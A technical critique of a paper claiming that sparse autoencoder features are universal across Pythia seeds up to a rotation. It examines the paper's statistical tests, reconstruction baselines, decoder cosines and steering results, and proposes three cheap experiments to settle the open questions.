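The p-value is valid only if the angles are independent draws. If they were, comparing 512 angles from one rotation with 5,120 simulated ones would typically give a gap of about 0.04. The 56 comparisons all gave gaps of 0.007 to 0.010 and p-values of about 1. When a hypothesis is true and a test's assumptions hold, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 56 values near 1 show that the assumptions are wrong.

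The angles of an orthogonal matrix depend on each other. They come in pairs, θ and −θ, and tend to be spaced apart, which makes them more evenly spread than independent draws. McCann tested each rotation separately to deal with this dependence, but the angles within each rotation are still dependent. A valid test would simulate many random rotations, measure the gap for each and compare the fitted rotations with them. It would also need to reject gaps that are too small, or it would still accept the signed shift.

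The average cosine of the angles has a similar problem. McCann gives 0.0006 both for the fitted rotations and as the theoretical prediction. The exact prediction is 0, so the second figure presumably comes from the simulation. The simulation's 5,120 eigenvalues come from only ten rotations, so its average cosine has a sampling error of about 0.0006.

The fitted rotations also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They come from eight pairs of models at seven points each, and every pair includes the same reference model. A transformer uses one basis for its whole residual stream, so if a pair of models differs by a rotation, the seven fits for that pair should nearly agree. Checking this would be easy and more informative than the eigenvalue test. If the seven rotations were unrelated, much of each one would be a fit to noise.

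A Procrustes fit between two unrelated clouds of Gaussian noise, with equal variance in every direction, is itself uniformly random, so even a perfect test of randomness couldn't show that two models have anything in common. The rotations between Pythia models may well be close to uniformly random, but we would see the same evidence in the paper if they weren't.

The individual entries of R are a better place to look for matching extreme coordinates than the nearest-permutation distance, which would hardly change if only two or three coordinates matched. An entry near 1 or −1 would link an extreme coordinate in one model to one with the same function in the other. In a uniformly random rotation of 512 coordinates, the largest of the 262,144 entries would be about 0.2.

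### What the recovered reconstructions show

The rise from negative scores to 0.85 or more is the most useful result in the paper. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain it, because the Pythia sample had 65,536 tokens, enough to bring chance alignment down to about 0.08.

McCann concludes that the dictionaries of features are universal up to a rotation. A baseline from the bracket model makes this doubtful. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors, but no features, scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while the rotated vectors from other copies scored between 0.976 and 0.990. A rotation that lines up the directions of large variance is therefore enough to recover most of the score.

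McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* uses the same baseline to show that a sibling model's unrotated vectors score worse than noise. That is a fair use, but comparing noise with the rotated vectors matters more. The paper gives no noise score for Pythia, so we can't tell how much of the 0.85 to 0.99 reflects more than covariance.

The negative scores before the rotation are also weak evidence for any particular cause of the mismatch, because any reconstruction of the right size that points in an unrelated direction scores about −1. Two models can also have different average vectors, which would lower the score further. McCann fitted the rotations to centred vectors, so some of the recovery may come from correcting the average.

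Other work confirms that explained variance is weak evidence about features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known feature directions. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Heap and colleagues likewise found that autoencoders trained on randomised Pythia models often reconstruct vectors about as well as autoencoders trained on the real models.

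Comparing feature activity is a more direct test. McCann ran the same texts through two models, encoded both sets of vectors with one autoencoder and measured whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5.

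This improvement is better evidence of shared structure than the reconstruction scores are, because matching covariances alone can't make two models respond to the same tokens. A few strong signals, such as whether a token is common or comes first in the text, might still account for much of the improvement. The correlations are also too low to support a claim that the features are the same. At a correlation of 0.44, one model's activity accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in the other's. McCann calls what remains after the rotation a small residual, which is hard to reconcile with these correlations.

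### Dictionaries that match too well

The cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between decoder directions conflict with the main claim. McCann computed them without rotating either model's coordinates and counted any cosine above 0.5 as a match.

If the two models differed by a uniformly random rotation, a feature's direction in one would correspond to a random direction in the other. Cosines between the two dictionaries would have a standard deviation of 0.044, and the largest of 4,096 cosines would be about 0.16. A cosine of 0.5 is more than 11 standard deviations from zero.

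Rotating the residual stream changes both the encoder's and the decoder's directions, so a rotation can't explain the puzzle as McCann proposes, with decoders that align and encoders that read from a rotated frame. Suppose the second model's vectors are x′ = Rx, and an autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D works on x. To do the same job on x′, it needs the encoder ERᵀ, which undoes the rotation before reading, and the decoder RD, which writes the result back in the new coordinates.

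The decoder directions may be similar because all the autoencoders started from the same random weights. If training moved the directions only slightly, they would still resemble each other afterward, regardless of what the models had learned. If each trained direction has a cosine of c with its starting direction, and the directions in the two autoencoders moved in unrelated ways, the cosine between corresponding trained directions would be about c². A value of 0.92 requires c to be about 0.96.

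Autoencoders can work surprisingly well even when their directions have moved little from their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. After 5 per cent of the autoencoder's training, most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values, but it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. In another experiment, they forced every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting value, and the autoencoder still explained 69 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent without the restriction.

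The amount of data suggests the same thing. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, whereas the sample for the Pythia autoencoders had 65,536 tokens, or 16 for each feature. If the autoencoders trained only briefly on this sample, their directions may not have moved far from their initial values.

Even two autoencoders trained on the same model don't usually match so well when they start from different weights. EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, reported in a blog post that two such autoencoders shared about 53 per cent of their features, despite seeing the same data in the same order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* gives a figure of 30 per cent for a much larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. It also found that the type of autoencoder McCann used is more stable, and the studies define a match differently, so the comparison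 is rough. It would still be odd for autoencoders trained on two different models to match better than autoencoders trained on the same one.

Shared starting weights remain a hypothesis, because McCann doesn't say how the autoencoders were initialised. Checking the released training code should settle the question. The hypothesis would also fit the negative reconstruction scores, since each encoder would still have adapted to its own model's vectors. It would also have to explain why only 62 per cent of features matched in the last layer. Training might have moved the directions further there, but McCann attributes the drop to the models' different unembeddings.

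The bracket model is less puzzling because its vectors have only 64 coordinates, which makes chance matches much closer, and because its shared input and output weights could keep some directions fixed.

### Steering vectors and drift during training

McCann also tested whether steering vectors work across seeds. For Pythia, each vector was the difference between a model's average internal vectors for two sets of 20 sentences, such as positive and negative ones. The vectors changed predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much when added to other models without rotation as they did in the original model, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this inverted transfer, meaning that the vectors have the opposite effect in other models.

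The KL divergence can't show inversion, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. The divergence is about 0.02 whether steering raises the probability of a positive word from 0.5 to 0.6 or lowers it to 0.4. A larger divergence shows that the borrowed vector disrupted the other model more. To show inversion, someone would have to find that a vector for positive sentiment makes positive words less likely.

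The rotation hypothesis doesn't predict inversion either. After a uniformly random rotation, a steering vector from one model would be almost at right angles to the corresponding vector in the other, so its intended effect should mostly disappear, leaving only side effects. The bracket model's "inverted" case fits that description. At half strength, the vector did nothing to its own model, so the 0.183 drop in the others' accuracy is damage rather than a reversal.

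One steering result does support the broader idea. In the copies with shared output weights, a direction for nesting depth worked almost exactly as well in the other copies as in the one it came from (a ratio of 1.02). Sharing the weights evidently kept that direction nearly the same across copies.

The abstract of *Features of SAEs are universal* says that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models. But the reported steering experiments used unrotated vectors, so the paper's prediction that rotating them would help is plausible but untested. Lee and colleagues successfully transferred steering vectors between larger models using a fitted linear map, which is better evidence that a similar method can work.

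McCann fitted a rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m training run, at layer 3. Its distance from the identity was 16.81, about half of 32. McCann concludes from this that drift during training covers about 50 per cent of the volume of the rotation group, which is the second reading that needs correcting.

In 512 dimensions, a rotation can be closer to the identity than practically all others and still turn by large angles. A distance of 16.81 corresponds to a trace of about 371. Since the trace of a uniformly random rotation has a standard deviation of 1, practically none of the group lies that close to the identity. But the average cosine of the rotation's angles is 371/512, or 0.72, the same as if every plane were turned by about 44 degrees.

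On this reading, much of the orientation the model had at step 3,000, only 2 per cent of the way through training, lasted until the end. This suggests that something early on, perhaps the starting weights, largely determines the orientation. But the evidence is only one comparison at one layer of one model, and *Features of SAEs are universal* calls it the most dubious part of its study.

### The failed tests on the bracket model

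The four tests with thresholds compare each copy of the bracket model with a reference description of how it works. For this description, McCann took the first trained copy, folded its gains into the weights and labelled the role of each part. The other copies in the table have the same input and output weights as the first copy.

| Test | Threshold | Reference copy | Four other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
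| Difference in outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019, with three passing |
| Largest average squared difference in weights, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of each component | Above 0.99 | Above 0.999 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

For the reference copy, the output test compares the model with the correct answers. The last row combines the causal and predictive tests because they use the same measurement across copies. McCann points out that the reference copy automatically passes these tests and the weight test, because its weights match themselves and the method for predicting a component's effect is mathematically equivalent to measuring it.

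The failures across copies are real, and the paper uses them to motivate the rotation hypothesis, but that reasoning doesn't work for the component effects. The test replaces the output of an attention head or MLP with its average and records how much the loss rises. If two models differed only by a rotation of the residual stream, the replacement would rotate too and the loss would rise by the same amount in both, giving a correlation of 1. The observed correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 therefore count against the idea that rotation is the main difference between the copies.

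One explanation is that the copies divide the work differently among their components, and another is that the search paired the wrong attention heads. Each correlation comes from only ten components, so the values are very uncertain. For the lowest, 0.52, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.87. Every copy clearly misses the threshold, but we can't say how much the copies really differ.

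The weight test has a different weakness. Its basic search tried 32 starting alignments for each copy and left errors of 0.49 to 0.58. Further adjustment of the rotation roughly halved them. McCann then asked whether a rotation could match the weights and the internal vectors at once, by minimising

(1 − λ) × weight error + λ × vector error

for λ equal to 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. For every λ above 0, both errors came out worse than when the search minimised the weight error alone. The paper concludes that the best rotations for weights and for vectors lie in separate regions, with no useful compromise between them.

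The formula as printed can't support that conclusion. When λ is 10, the first term becomes −9 times the weight error, so making the weights match worse improves the objective. The same is true at 100. When λ is 1, only the vector error remains. A Procrustes fit gives the rotation that minimizes this error, so a search that ends with a larger vector error than before has failed to find the minimum. Only the 0.1 setting tests a compromise between the two errors, and the optimizer may have failed there too.

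McCann also reports that aligning the reference copy with itself gives an error of about 10⁻¹⁰, and takes this as evidence that the search is adequate. This would be a strong control if the program first scrambled one copy with a random symmetry and then had to undo it, because otherwise the search may have started at the correct alignment.

### What survives and what would settle the rest

The practical warning holds up. An autoencoder trained on one seed can't be used directly on another, even when the models have the same design and behave similarly, and high cosines between decoder directions don't rule this problem out. McCann's recommendation to also report reconstruction scores across models, before and after a fitted rotation, is good and works best with a noise baseline.

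A single rotation also aligns a good deal of one Pythia model's activity with another's, raising the feature correlations from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, but the agreement is only partial. Neither the claim that the models share their features nor the claim that their rotations are uniformly random has adequate support yet. The component tests suggest that even tiny models differ by more than a rotation.

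Three experiments that need little compute would answer most of the remaining questions. McCann's whole study ran on one consumer graphics card, and the Pythia rotation analysis takes about five minutes once the vectors are stored and the autoencoders are trained.

1. **Rotate the dictionaries.** Apply each fitted rotation to one autoencoder's decoder directions and match them again. If the models share features up to a random rotation, the cosines should be about 0.16 before the rotation and high after it. If the autoencoders only share their starting weights, the cosines should be high before it and about 0.16 after it. Retraining one autoencoder from new starting weights would confirm the answer.
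2. **Add noise and shuffled pairs to the Pythia results.** Score Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance, then fit a rotation to randomly paired tokens and score that on new documents. The shuffled fit will still tend to line up the directions of largest variance. If either control comes close to the scores of 0.85 to 0.99, those scores are not evidence of shared features.
3. **Separate the starting weights from the data order.** The nine Pythia-70m seeds change both at once. The page for EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* lists three 160-million-parameter models that differ from the original only in data order and three that differ only in starting weights. Fitting a rotation between the original and each of the six needs no training and no autoencoders. If the starting weights set the orientation, the models that share them should give a trace far above zero, and the others a trace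 within about 2 or 3 of it. If all six traces are near zero, a change in the order of the text is enough to scramble the coordinates.
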